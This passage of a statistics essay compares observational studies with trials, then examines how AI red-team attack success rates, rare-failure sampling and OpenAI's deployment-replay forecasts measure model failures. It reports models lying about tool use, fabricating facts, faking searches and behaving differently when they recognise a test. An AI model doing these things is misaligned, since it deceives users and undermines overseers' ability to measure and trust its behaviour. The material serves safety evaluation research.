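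The programme chose trials it could imitate reasonably well using insurance claims. After seeing the results, the researchers divided the trials into 16 whose design they had imitated closely and 16 where an important feature had no equivalent in the claims.

| Measure of agreement | All 32 | 16 close imitations | 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between trial and claims results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
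| Full or partial agreement on statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Claims estimate inside the trial's 95% interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Gap smaller than 1.96 standard errors | 75% | 88% | 69% |

Even if the claims study were unbiased and exactly as precise as the trial, its estimate would fall inside the trial's interval only about 83% of the time, and the gap between the two estimates would be under 1.96 standard errors 95% of the time. By these standards, the close imitations did about as well as anyone could expect, and the others did clearly worse.

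Many of the failures had little to do with confounding. IMPACT, a trial of an inhaler for chronic lung disease, found a ratio of 0.85, but the claims study found 1.13. Patients had to stop their usual medication at the start of the trial, which can make them temporarily worse. Ordinary patients do not do this, so the two studies measured the effects of different changes in treatment. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later analysis of 29 of the pairs traced much of the disagreement to three features of the trials: treatment that started in hospital, usual medication that patients had to stop, and effects that took a long time to appear.

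Checks on control outcomes did not reliably detect these problems. The researchers examined 35 outcomes for which they knew roughly what to expect, such as pneumonia in a comparison of two drugs that should not affect it. The claims data gave the expected result for all but six (83%). In five of those six cases, the main result still agreed well with the trial. Of the five trials where the gap exceeded three standard errors, four, including IMPACT, had passed their control check.

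Agreement is lower in a less selected group of studies. Wang and colleagues reviewed 106 pairs from 49 publications, including the RCT DUPLICATE pairs, and found a correlation of 0.58 between the observational and trial estimates. The correlation was 0.83 among the 62 pairs in which the observational study closely imitated the trial. On average the two estimates were almost the same, with a ratio of 0.97. But in nearly all these studies the researchers could have known the trial's result before they began, and only about a third of the publications had a public protocol. RCT DUPLICATE predicted the results of two trials before they came out and agreed with both, though one had such a wide interval that agreement was likely anyway.

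A small average difference does not help an analyst who has one dataset, because positive and negative biases cancel in an average over many drugs but not in a combined estimate for one drug. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* analysed 29 earlier reviews and also found little average difference between observational studies and trials. Even so, it classed 43% of the differences as extreme, and in 18% of comparisons the two kinds of study differed significantly, with estimates in opposite directions.

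### Real biases compared with the trial's noise

The RCT DUPLICATE results allow a rough estimate of where real biases fall on the performance curve. Wang and Schneeweiss report the gap between each trial and the claims study that imitated it, measured in standard errors of the gap. If each pair differed only by chance, the squared gaps would average about 1. They average 1.5 for the 16 close imitations and 5.8 for the 14 others with a usable result. Subtracting 1 and taking the square root gives a typical bias of about 0.7 standard errors for the close imitations and 2.2 for the others. The programme required claims studies to have at least as much statistical power as the trial, so these biases are probably up to 1.4 times larger when measured in the trial's standard errors.

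The typical bias for close imitations is therefore in the range where cross-validation helps or makes little difference, while for the others it is near the point where cross-validation does the most harm. The estimate for close imitations depends heavily on one blood-pressure trial, ONTARGET, which accounts for almost half the sum of their squared gaps. Without it, the squared gaps average about 0.9, which shows no sign of bias.

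Most of these were large trials, some with more than 15,000 patients. A trial a tenth of the size would have a standard error about 3.2 times larger, so a bias of 2.2 to 3.1 standard errors in the large trial would be only 0.7 to 1 standard errors in the small one. Even the looser imitations might then be worth including. The case for combining sources is therefore strongest when the trial is small, although that is also when a bad source is hardest to detect.

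Chen and colleagues applied their soft threshold to ten of the programme's trials, using differences in the proportion of patients who had an event. They report that all ten combined estimates fall inside the corresponding trial's 95% interval. This was guaranteed, because their cutoff lets the combined estimate move at most about 1.6 trial standard errors from the trial's own estimate, and the interval extends 1.96 on each side.

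Their figures are more useful for showing how much the choice of rule matters. In CANVAS, another trial of a diabetes drug, the treatment reduced events by 1.68 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.62. The claims data gave a reduction of 0.29 points. The soft threshold gives a combined estimate of 0.74 points, while cross-validation with many folds would give about 1.40.

The same trial also shows that the apparent bias can depend on how researchers express the effect. The claims data make the drug look much less effective than the trial does when the effect is measured in percentage points, but more effective when it is measured as a hazard ratio (0.77 against the trial's 0.86). A likely reason is that patients in the claims data had fewer events and stayed on treatment for less time, so even a larger proportional reduction prevented fewer events per hundred patients. Combining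 the sources would therefore weaken the estimated benefit in percentage points and strengthen it on the hazard ratio scale.

None of these comparisons directly measures the error of a combined estimate, because nobody knows the true effect in a real trial. A better test would treat the result of a very large trial as the truth. Researchers would draw many small trials at random from its patients, combine each with the matching claims data, and compare the results with the full trial's. This would measure the error when the bias is real rather than simulated. Doing this well would take many large trials, because even CANVAS, with 10,142 patients, has a standard error more than a third the size of its estimated effect.

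## What a red-team failure rate measures

In AI safety, the nearest equivalent of a small trial is the red-team test, in which people or programs try to make an AI system misbehave. Testers choose the prompts and run them under fixed conditions, and a grader, which can be a person or a model, decides which outputs count as failures. Testers usually report the attack success rate, the fraction of attempts that the grader judged successful.

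This control does not make the rate an unbiased estimate of anything outside the test. Most red-team tests neither assign treatments at random, as a trial does, nor sample at random, as an opinion poll does. Testers pick prompts they expect to cause trouble, so the rate describes the model's behaviour on those prompts. It also depends on the attack procedure, the grader and how testers combine repeated attempts.

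### The target behind an attack success rate

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a target quantity. To define that quantity, testers have to state what counts as success, which harmful requests are of interest, how common each request is, and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows. They also need a rule for combining several attempts at the same request. Two rates are comparable only if it makes sense to compare their targets and each rate validly measures its own target.

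Published comparisons often fail the first condition. In one study, a new attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and an established method on 31%, against the same model. But the new method was scored on the most harmful-looking of 392 answers to each request, and the established method on a single answer. If each answer had a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 would be 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The difference between the methods could therefore come entirely from the number of attempts.

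Chouldechova and colleagues also put plain harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no attack method. The model gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. An earlier comparison of 17 attack methods on the same model also counted the best of about 50 tries, and its top method reached 88%. The two studies used different graders, so the five-point gap means little.

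Both ways of counting can be right. The chance of at least one success matters when a determined attacker can keep trying, and the single-answer rate gives the fraction of answers that are harmful.

The second condition can fail because of the grader. Let α be the true success rate, r the share of real failures that the grader catches, and f the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. The long-run average of the reported rate is

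rα + f(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true failure rate of 0.50, and a grader that is right 80% of the time on each. The grader reports rates of 0.60 and 0.46 if it flags 90% of real failures (r) and 30% of non-failures (f) for the first system, but 76% and 16% for the second. In a real case they cite, changing the grader reversed a ranking. A rule-based grader gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a grader based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

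A grader can also fail to grade a response. According to *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the main grader in one test declined to grade 240 of 8,003 responses. Counting those refusals as safe outputs would have lowered the attack success rates by 7 to 9 percentage points.

### Comparisons inside the test

Testers can run the same prompt with and without a safeguard, and the model starts afresh each time, so they can observe both outcomes, unlike researchers in a job-training trial. Each prompt serves as its own control, so differences between prompts cannot confound the comparison. Chance still affects the outputs, so testers need many prompts or many runs. Human attackers, however, learn from one attempt to the next, so a study that uses them should randomise which version of the system each person faces.

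*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports a comparison of this kind, with 300 attempts per safeguard. Without any safeguard, 74% of attempts succeeded. A guard model, a separate model that screens for harmful content, reduced this to 3%. Another safeguard reduced it only to 65%. Of the 300 attempts, 43 succeeded only without this second safeguard and 15 only with it, a difference of 28, or 9.3 percentage points. The standard error is about 2.5 points. It would have been about 3.7 if the two conditions had used different prompts, so using the same prompts reduced the standard error more than doubling the number of attempts would have.

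These are causal effects, but only for those prompts under those conditions. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) compares two protocols for testing one safeguard. Under the realistic protocol, the safeguard can read only what the attacker sent, as it would in real use. Under the generous protocol, it receives more. In one test on GPT-4o mini, the 95% interval for the drop in attack success was 43 to 63 percentage points under the generous protocol and 3 to 27 points under the realistic one. The realistic interval includes zero in four of the study's seven combinations of model and attack.

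A failure rate without a comparison does not identify any effect. For example, a rate of 3% could come from a well-defended system under a strong attack or an undefended system under a weak one.

### What zero failures can show

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how high the failure rate could be when a test finds no failures, using AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. If each prompt independently has a chance p of producing a failure, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)⁵²⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 0.57%, so zero failures in 520 prompts puts the rate below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives nearly the same limit.

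If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the test produces no failures 59% of the time. The table gives this probability for other failure rates and test sizes. The last column shows how many prompts are needed to bring this probability below 5%.

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
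| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |

Such tests can provide a good deal of evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones, so Kaur does not conclude that they are worthless. A clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if the true failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%.

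When a human expert adjusts each of a hundred prompts in response to the last answer, the whole campaign counts as one trial. The strength of the evidence from a campaign that finds nothing depends on how often the same team would break unsafe models and how often it would break acceptable ones. If it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a campaign that finds nothing is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. If it breaks 85% of acceptable models instead, the ratio is only 1.5. Laboratories can estimate how often a team breaks unsafe models by letting it attack a model with a known weakness, but Kaur finds that almost none publish this figure.

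### Clustering and effective sample size

These calculations treat prompts as independent, but many test sets consist of variations on a few templates. A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others, so each extra version adds less information than a new request would. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. Applying the zero-failure formula to 153 prompts instead of 520 raises the upper bound from 0.57% to 1.9%.

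Kaur warns that this substitution is only a rough guide and recommends a model in which the failure rate varies between templates. With the same correlation, the beta-binomial, the standard model of this type, gives a bound of about 1.2%, which is still twice the bound for independent prompts.

Real correlations can be much higher than 0.1. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in simulated workplaces, found a correlation of 0.48 between repeated trials of the same task. At that level, five trials of one task give about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, and an unlimited number would give only as much as about 2.1. Running new tasks therefore adds much more information than repeating old ones. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions per underlying rule, the correlation between questions on the same rule is about 0.9, so its more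 than 5,000 questions carry roughly as much information as 130 independent ones.

The safeguard comparison above has the same weakness, since its 300 attempts are 100 requests run three times each. The 9.3-point difference is about 3.8 standard errors if the attempts are independent. If the three runs of each request always gave the same result, the difference would be about 2.2 standard errors, which is weaker evidence but still suggests a real effect.

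Some published results don't allow this kind of check. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Kaur points out that readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

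### Why the bound does not extend to deployment

Even with thousands of independent prompts, a clean result puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for the kind of prompts in the test. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request in English but complies with one in ten in another language, and 5% of harmful requests in real use are in that language and the rest are in English. An English-only test of any size will be clean, but the failure rate on harmful requests in real use will be 0.5%. Kaur makes the general point that without an assumption linking the test prompts to those in deployment, a clean test sets no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment.

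A developer could reply that the test prompts were harder than ordinary ones, so a model that passed the test should do at least as well in use. This is itself a linking assumption, which is reasonable when experts have spent weeks attacking the weakness in question but doubtful for failures that nobody tried to provoke and for models that recognise a test and behave better in it.

Kaur also compared the wording of two public test sets with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale where identical texts score 1, similarity averaged about 0.18 among the test prompts but less than 0.06 between test prompts and real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't measure how closely the test sets resemble real attacks.

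Conversely, a high attack success rate on prompts that ordinary users never write is weak evidence of how often those users will see a failure.

### Over-sampling hard cases with known probabilities

Testers can deliberately favour hard cases and still get an unbiased estimate if they draw cases from a defined population, know each case's chance of selection, and weight each result by the inverse of that chance. A case with a 1-in-10 chance of selection then counts as ten cases.

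Suppose a system handles a million conversations, and a cheap filter marks 10,000 of them as risky. The system failed in 500 of the risky conversations (5%) and in 99 of the other 990,000 (0.01%), so the true overall rate is 0.06%. Reviewers can check 2,000 conversations, and they draw 1,000 at random from each group. On average they find 50 failures in the risky group and 0.1 in the other, which is a raw rate of 2.5%, about 40 times too high. Each risky conversation in the sample stands for 10 and each of the others for 990, so the weighted total is

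50 × 10 + 0.1 × 990 = 599

This is the true number of failures. The standard error is about 320 failures, compared with about 550 for a simple random sample of 2,000. Over-sampling the risky group gives the same precision as a simple random sample of about 5,800.

The estimate is unbiased, but it can be badly off in any single sample. In about 90% of samples, reviewers find no failures in the larger group and estimate a total of about 500. In the rest, they find at least one and estimate about 1,500 or more. Finding none in 1,000 is also consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3% in that group, which would be nearly 3,000 failures. Checking more risky conversations would hardly reduce the uncertainty, because most of it comes from failures that the filter missed.

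Pinterest already uses this approach to measure the prevalence of harmful posts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has run daily for over a year. It is more likely to select a post if many people saw it and a model considers it risky, but every post has some chance of selection. The risk score affects only a post's chance of selection and its weight in the estimate, and a separate language model decides whether the post breaks the rules.

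Weighting does not correct the grader's mistakes, which matter more when failures are rare. If 0.1% of views go to content that breaks the rules, and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of everything it flags is harmless. Dobi and colleagues can correct for this by solving the grader formula for the true rate:

α = (reported rate − f) / (r − f)

With r = 0.9 and f = 0.1%, a reported rate of 0.19% is corrected to 0.10%. The correction needs a precise value of f, and estimating an error rate of 0.1% takes thousands of human labels.

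*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weights to estimate how likely a new system is to fail in a way that testers have not yet seen. Its guarantee requires a known limit on how much more common any task is in deployment than in testing. Testers can ensure this by drawing a fixed share of tasks from the deployment distribution. For example, if they draw a tenth of the tasks this way, no weight can exceed ten.

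Most red-team prompts do not fit this scheme. A prompt that an expert invented has no known probability of selection from a defined population, so its result cannot be weighted by the inverse of that probability. Weighting the results afterwards requires a separate estimate of how common such prompts are in use.

### Importance sampling for very rare failures

Over-sampling with inverse weights is a form of importance sampling, which works best when failures are concentrated in a few kinds of input. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found such a concentration in school mathematics problems built from templates, each with about 100,000 versions. In one template, about 82% of a model's errors came from problems containing the fraction 2/7. Their method learns which versions cause errors, samples those more often and reweights the results. In the best case,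 it needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling. The weights were exact because the template defines every possible problem and its probability.

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt, and only a tiny fraction of them may be harmful. According to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), a tester needs about a million answers to measure a rate of 1 in 100,000 directly. That many answers would include only about ten failures on average, which gives a standard error of roughly a third of the rate.

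Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce this cost by sampling from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and q(x) the probability that the altered model does. The estimate is

average over sampled answers of [p(x)/q(x)] × (1 if x is harmful, 0 if not)

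Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 times, and the altered model gives it once in 10. A sample of 1,000 answers from the altered model contains it about 100 times. Each occurrence has a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimate is 100 × 0.001 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 answers from the original model would usually not contain the harmful answer at all.

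Angell and colleagues tested the method on five small open models and 313 harmful requests, and checked it against direct counts from 10,000 answers per request. The importance-sampling estimates generally agreed with the direct counts and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Checking only one answer per request can miss many failures. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 answers was harmful for 74% of them.

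That check leaves out every request for which direct sampling found no harmful answer, which is more than 70% of the requests for two of the five models. It therefore supports the method only down to rates of about 1 in 10,000. Some published estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion, and nothing in the study can confirm them. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and the experiments cover only single-turn conversations with models that do not reason at length before answering.

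The altered model must also produce the same kinds of failure as the original. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) tested this in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, using security flaws in short pieces of code. Reweighting was accurate when the flaw could take only one form. When it could take several, the altered model sometimes produced the wrong ones. In one task with a true failure rate of about 1 in 8,000, two versions of the reweighting method gave estimates more than 60 times too low. Their 95% intervals were also far below the true rate, because the analysis had no record of the missing failures. In another task, a single rare failure made one of the estimates 11 times too high. The cause is the same as in the conversation example, where most samples contained no failure from the larger group.

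Reichherzer and colleagues propose measuring the failure rate in an altered model where failures are common, and extrapolating back to the original. The extrapolated rate was within a factor of three of the direct count in 37 of 41 cases, but in one it was about eight times too low. The extrapolation assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes at a steady pace as the alteration is reduced. Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model, pausing partway through to copy the unfinished answers that look most likely to turn harmful and drop some of the others. They then weight the answers to correct for the copying and dropping, so the estimate stays unbiased even if they guess poorly which answers are risky, though poor guesses make it less precise.

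The methods for sampling answers estimate a failure rate for one prompt, and small changes in wording can change that rate greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. If one user in a thousand chose that rewording and the rest used the original, the average rate would be about 200 times the original's. The failure rate in deployment therefore depends on how often people use each wording, which testers cannot learn from the model's answers.

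## What deployment logs and replayed conversations measure

A deployment log shows how often people send each kind of prompt, which red-team testers can only guess. Real users write the prompts in their own words, and the system runs under its normal conditions. Logs are also very large. A behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 responses appears about 70 times in a sample of 700,000, which gives a standard error of about 12% of the rate. With a perfect grader, a random sample from the log would give a precise and unbiased estimate of the deployed system's failure rate for the users and period the log covers.

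Logs are less reliable for the questions developers usually have, such as whether a new safeguard works or how a new model will behave once it replaces the old one.

### What a log leaves out

In ordinary use, nobody assigns models or safeguards to conversations at random. GPT-6 Astra can apply a stricter refusal boundary to users whom OpenAI flags as potentially high-risk, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Suppose the stricter setting halves these users' failure rate from 2% to 1%, while everyone else has a rate of 0.1%. In the log, the failure rate would be ten times as high under the stricter setting as under the normal one. This is confounding, as in the job-training survey. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes another possible source. That model's safeguards sometimes interfere with harmless requests, so users can easily retry a prompt on a less capable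 model, which may then receive an unusually large share of borderline requests.

A developer could turn the deployment log into a trial by randomising which users get a new safeguard, but only with a system it is already willing to release.

Comparing one model's log with its predecessor's is also risky, because the users, their requests and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) change over time. Williams and colleagues tracked failure rates week by week and found that, for a typical kind of failure, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of this variation.

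Williams and colleagues use only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They exclude temporary chats, business accounts, employees, the coding tool Codex, outside software that calls the models directly, and conversations with attached files. Someone planning a crime might well prefer a temporary chat, so dangerous requests could be more common in the excluded traffic.

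Finally, analysts count only the failures they know to look for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer. OpenAI now calls this behaviour calculator hacking, but was not tracking it when it released the model.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation avoids the assignment problem by giving the new model conversations that people had with the old one. It has four steps:

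1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Let the new model write the next response, with tools and settings as close as possible to those in real use.
3. Have a grader label the responses. The fraction that show a given failure is the forecast for that failure.
4. After the release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model, and compare.

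Both models can answer the same openings, so differences between users cannot confound the comparison, just as with paired prompts in a red-team test. But the replay measures how often the new model would fail in the old model's conversations. This equals its failure rate after release only if the new model doesn't change what people ask. The old model also wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, and the new model writes only one response. In preliminary experiments, longer replays did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

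Williams and colleagues at OpenAI studied four releases of ChatGPT's reasoning models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. They used about 200,000 conversations for each of the first three releases and about 700,000 for the last. GPT-5 graded the responses for 20 categories of failure. Eleven are disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine are ways of misleading the user, such as inventing the results of a tool.

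The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective, but those for GPT-5.4 come closer to real predictions. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, then made the replays more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April. By then people had been using the model for more than a month, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April.

### How accurate the forecasts were

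The replays were good at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. Among disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, they predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual test, Challenging Prompts, uses real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, and it was correct in 7 of the 13 (54%). When the misleading behaviours, which Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, were included, the replays were correct in 84% of cases.

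The difference between the two methods is less certain than the percentages make it look. They disagreed in five of the 13 cases, and the replays were right in all five. Three of these concerned extremist content, where Challenging Prompts found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. Excluding the extremism cases, the replays got 9 of 10 right and Challenging Prompts 7 of 10. For rates that changed by less than 1.5-fold, the replays got 8 of 14 right and Challenging Prompts 9 of 14.

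The replays also forecast the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, and Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. But a forecast that nothing will change also does well, because some failures are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the replays and 0.87 for repeating the GPT-5.2 rates, and the median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

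Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the replays would beat the "no change" forecast, but the results do not support it (p = 0.66). The table gives failures per 100,000 responses for six of the 20 categories.

| Failure | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
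| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The statistical test scores a forecast by how improbable the observed number of failures would be if the forecast were right, so common failures affect the score most. The replays' good forecast for lying about tools almost exactly offsets their poor forecast for fabricated facts. Most of the remaining gap between the two forecasts' scores comes from calculator hacking, where the observed rate was about 21 times the replays' forecast. Without that category, the two forecasts would have scored almost the same.

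The replays did better than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5-fold, and in 3 of the other 9. OpenAI emphasises the categories with large changes because they matter most for a release decision. But a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on categories chosen because they changed, and nobody knows before the release which ones those will be.

### Where the errors came from

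A forecast can be wrong because the replay is unrealistic or because people's conversations have changed. Williams and colleagues separate these causes with an extra replay, in which GPT-5.4 answers openings from its own real conversations. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for the failure rate when GPT-5.4 answers openings from GPT-5.2's conversations, and r(5.4 → 5.4) for the rate in the extra replay. Then

forecast / real rate = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / real rate]

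In the first bracket, the model and the replay system stay the same and only the conversations differ. In the second, the model and the source of the conversations stay the same, so a ratio far from 1 points to an unrealistic replay. The two errors can partly cancel if one ratio is above 1 and the other is below 1.

The largest errors came mainly from the replay system. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfectly realistic replay, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The replay system alone therefore made the forecast for calculator hacking at least eight times too low. They suspect the main cause was that they sampled responses with different software from that used in production, which they have since corrected.

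For GPT-5.6, OpenAI compared a replay using the new model with one using GPT-5.5. If the replay system distorts both rates by the same factor, the distortion cancels in their ratio. Using this ratio would have improved the harassment forecast for GPT-5.4. The replays gave 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, a fall of 3%. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of about 54, much closer than 36.5 to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4. But across the nine disallowed-content categories with published figures, the same correction would have improved four forecasts and worsened four, and the typical error would have fallen only from about 1.5-fold to 1.4-fold.

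OpenAI has since improved the replay system. When it replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, the median error was 1.2-fold, which is mostly consistent with chance. But the system had changed so much that OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5 before that model's release.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore have another language model imitate the tools. They give it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then asked a separate model which of two sessions was real. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the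 imitating model had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### New and rare failures

Researchers can use replayed conversations to find new kinds of failure as well as to count known ones. In a retrospective test, an automated search of GPT-5.1's replayed responses found calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have caught it before the release. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real responses, found no new kind of misaligned behaviour, and concluded that none occurs more often than about once in 35,000 responses.

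The reasoning resembles the zero-failure calculation for red-team tests. A failure with a rate of 1 in 35,000 would appear about 20 times in 700,000 responses, and the chance that it would appear fewer than ten times is about 0.5%. With up to ten new kinds of failure at that rate, the chance that at least one would appear fewer than ten times is at most about 5%. The conclusion also depends on the search detecting every kind that appears at least ten times, and the main evidence that it does is its detection of calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

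OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Replaying old conversations may also never trigger a failure that depends on a new ability or tool. For these reasons, OpenAI continues to use red-team tests. Its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

### Converting test results into production rates

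To compare Challenging Prompts with the replays, Williams and colleagues had to turn its results into forecasts. On its hate prompts, GPT-5 failed 11.7% of the time, while its real rate of hateful responses was about 0.011%. An average of two such numbers would be hard to interpret. They instead fitted a relationship between test results and production rates on past releases:

log q = α log x + β

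x is the failure rate in the test and q is the failure rate in production. Each category has its own α and β, fitted to GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. This is a calibration, so it doesn't weight either source. The test rate can be far from the production rate as long as the relationship between them is stable, because β accounts for any constant ratio between them.

For hate, the published figures give an α of about 0.16, so a tenfold rise in the test rate corresponds to only about a 1.4-fold rise in the production rate. GPT-5.4 failed on 5.7% of the hate prompts, which converts to a forecast of 18.6 per 100,000, compared with an actual rate of 39.0.

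Three past releases are too few to fit this relationship reliably. For sexual content, the model with the highest test rate had the lowest production rate, and the fitted α is about −1. GPT-5.4 failed more often in the test than GPT-5.2, so the calibration predicted that the production rate would fall from 88.7 to 53.9 per 100,000. It rose to 110.2. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, a result far outside the range of the earlier ones, and the forecast was 0.7 against a real rate of 11.4.

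The replays scored better than the calibrated test in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). This is weak evidence, because Williams and colleagues corrected an error in the calibration after seeing the outcomes, and they do not treat the result as confirmatory. The forecasts registered before the release give a p-value of 0.13. The calibrated test is also a weak baseline, since repeating the GPT-5.2 rates would have been closer to the truth than the calibrated test in five of the nine categories.

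More releases would help only if the relationship between test results and real use stays the same. Testers often build adversarial prompts from attacks that worked on earlier models. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do worse than GPT-6 Astra on one such set partly because attacking programs designed its prompts to break earlier models. A newer model can then improve more on the test than in real use.

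### Models that recognise a test

Models can often distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own work came from tests. It labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests, 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed conversations. It usually recognised the tests by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mislabelled mostly involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

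A model that can identify a test when asked may not reason about whether it is being tested while doing a task. Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for explicit remarks that it was in an alignment test. Such remarks appeared in 1.2% of transcripts from one group of alignment tests, 26.8% from another, and 0.018% of real conversations.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make the model look safer than it is. In a post on how models reason about oversight, OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that models took more covert harmful actions when researchers removed this awareness, and fewer when researchers added it.

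Other evidence points the opposite way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied agents that encounter a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models handled these situations worse in tests than in comparable real work. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing what the test measured shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. The models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly also had the largest gaps between tests and real work.

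Evaluation awareness can therefore bias measured failure rates up or down, by an amount that depends on the model and on its prediction of what the testers want. A developer cannot correct for this by raising every measured rate by a fixed factor.

### Public conversations as a substitute

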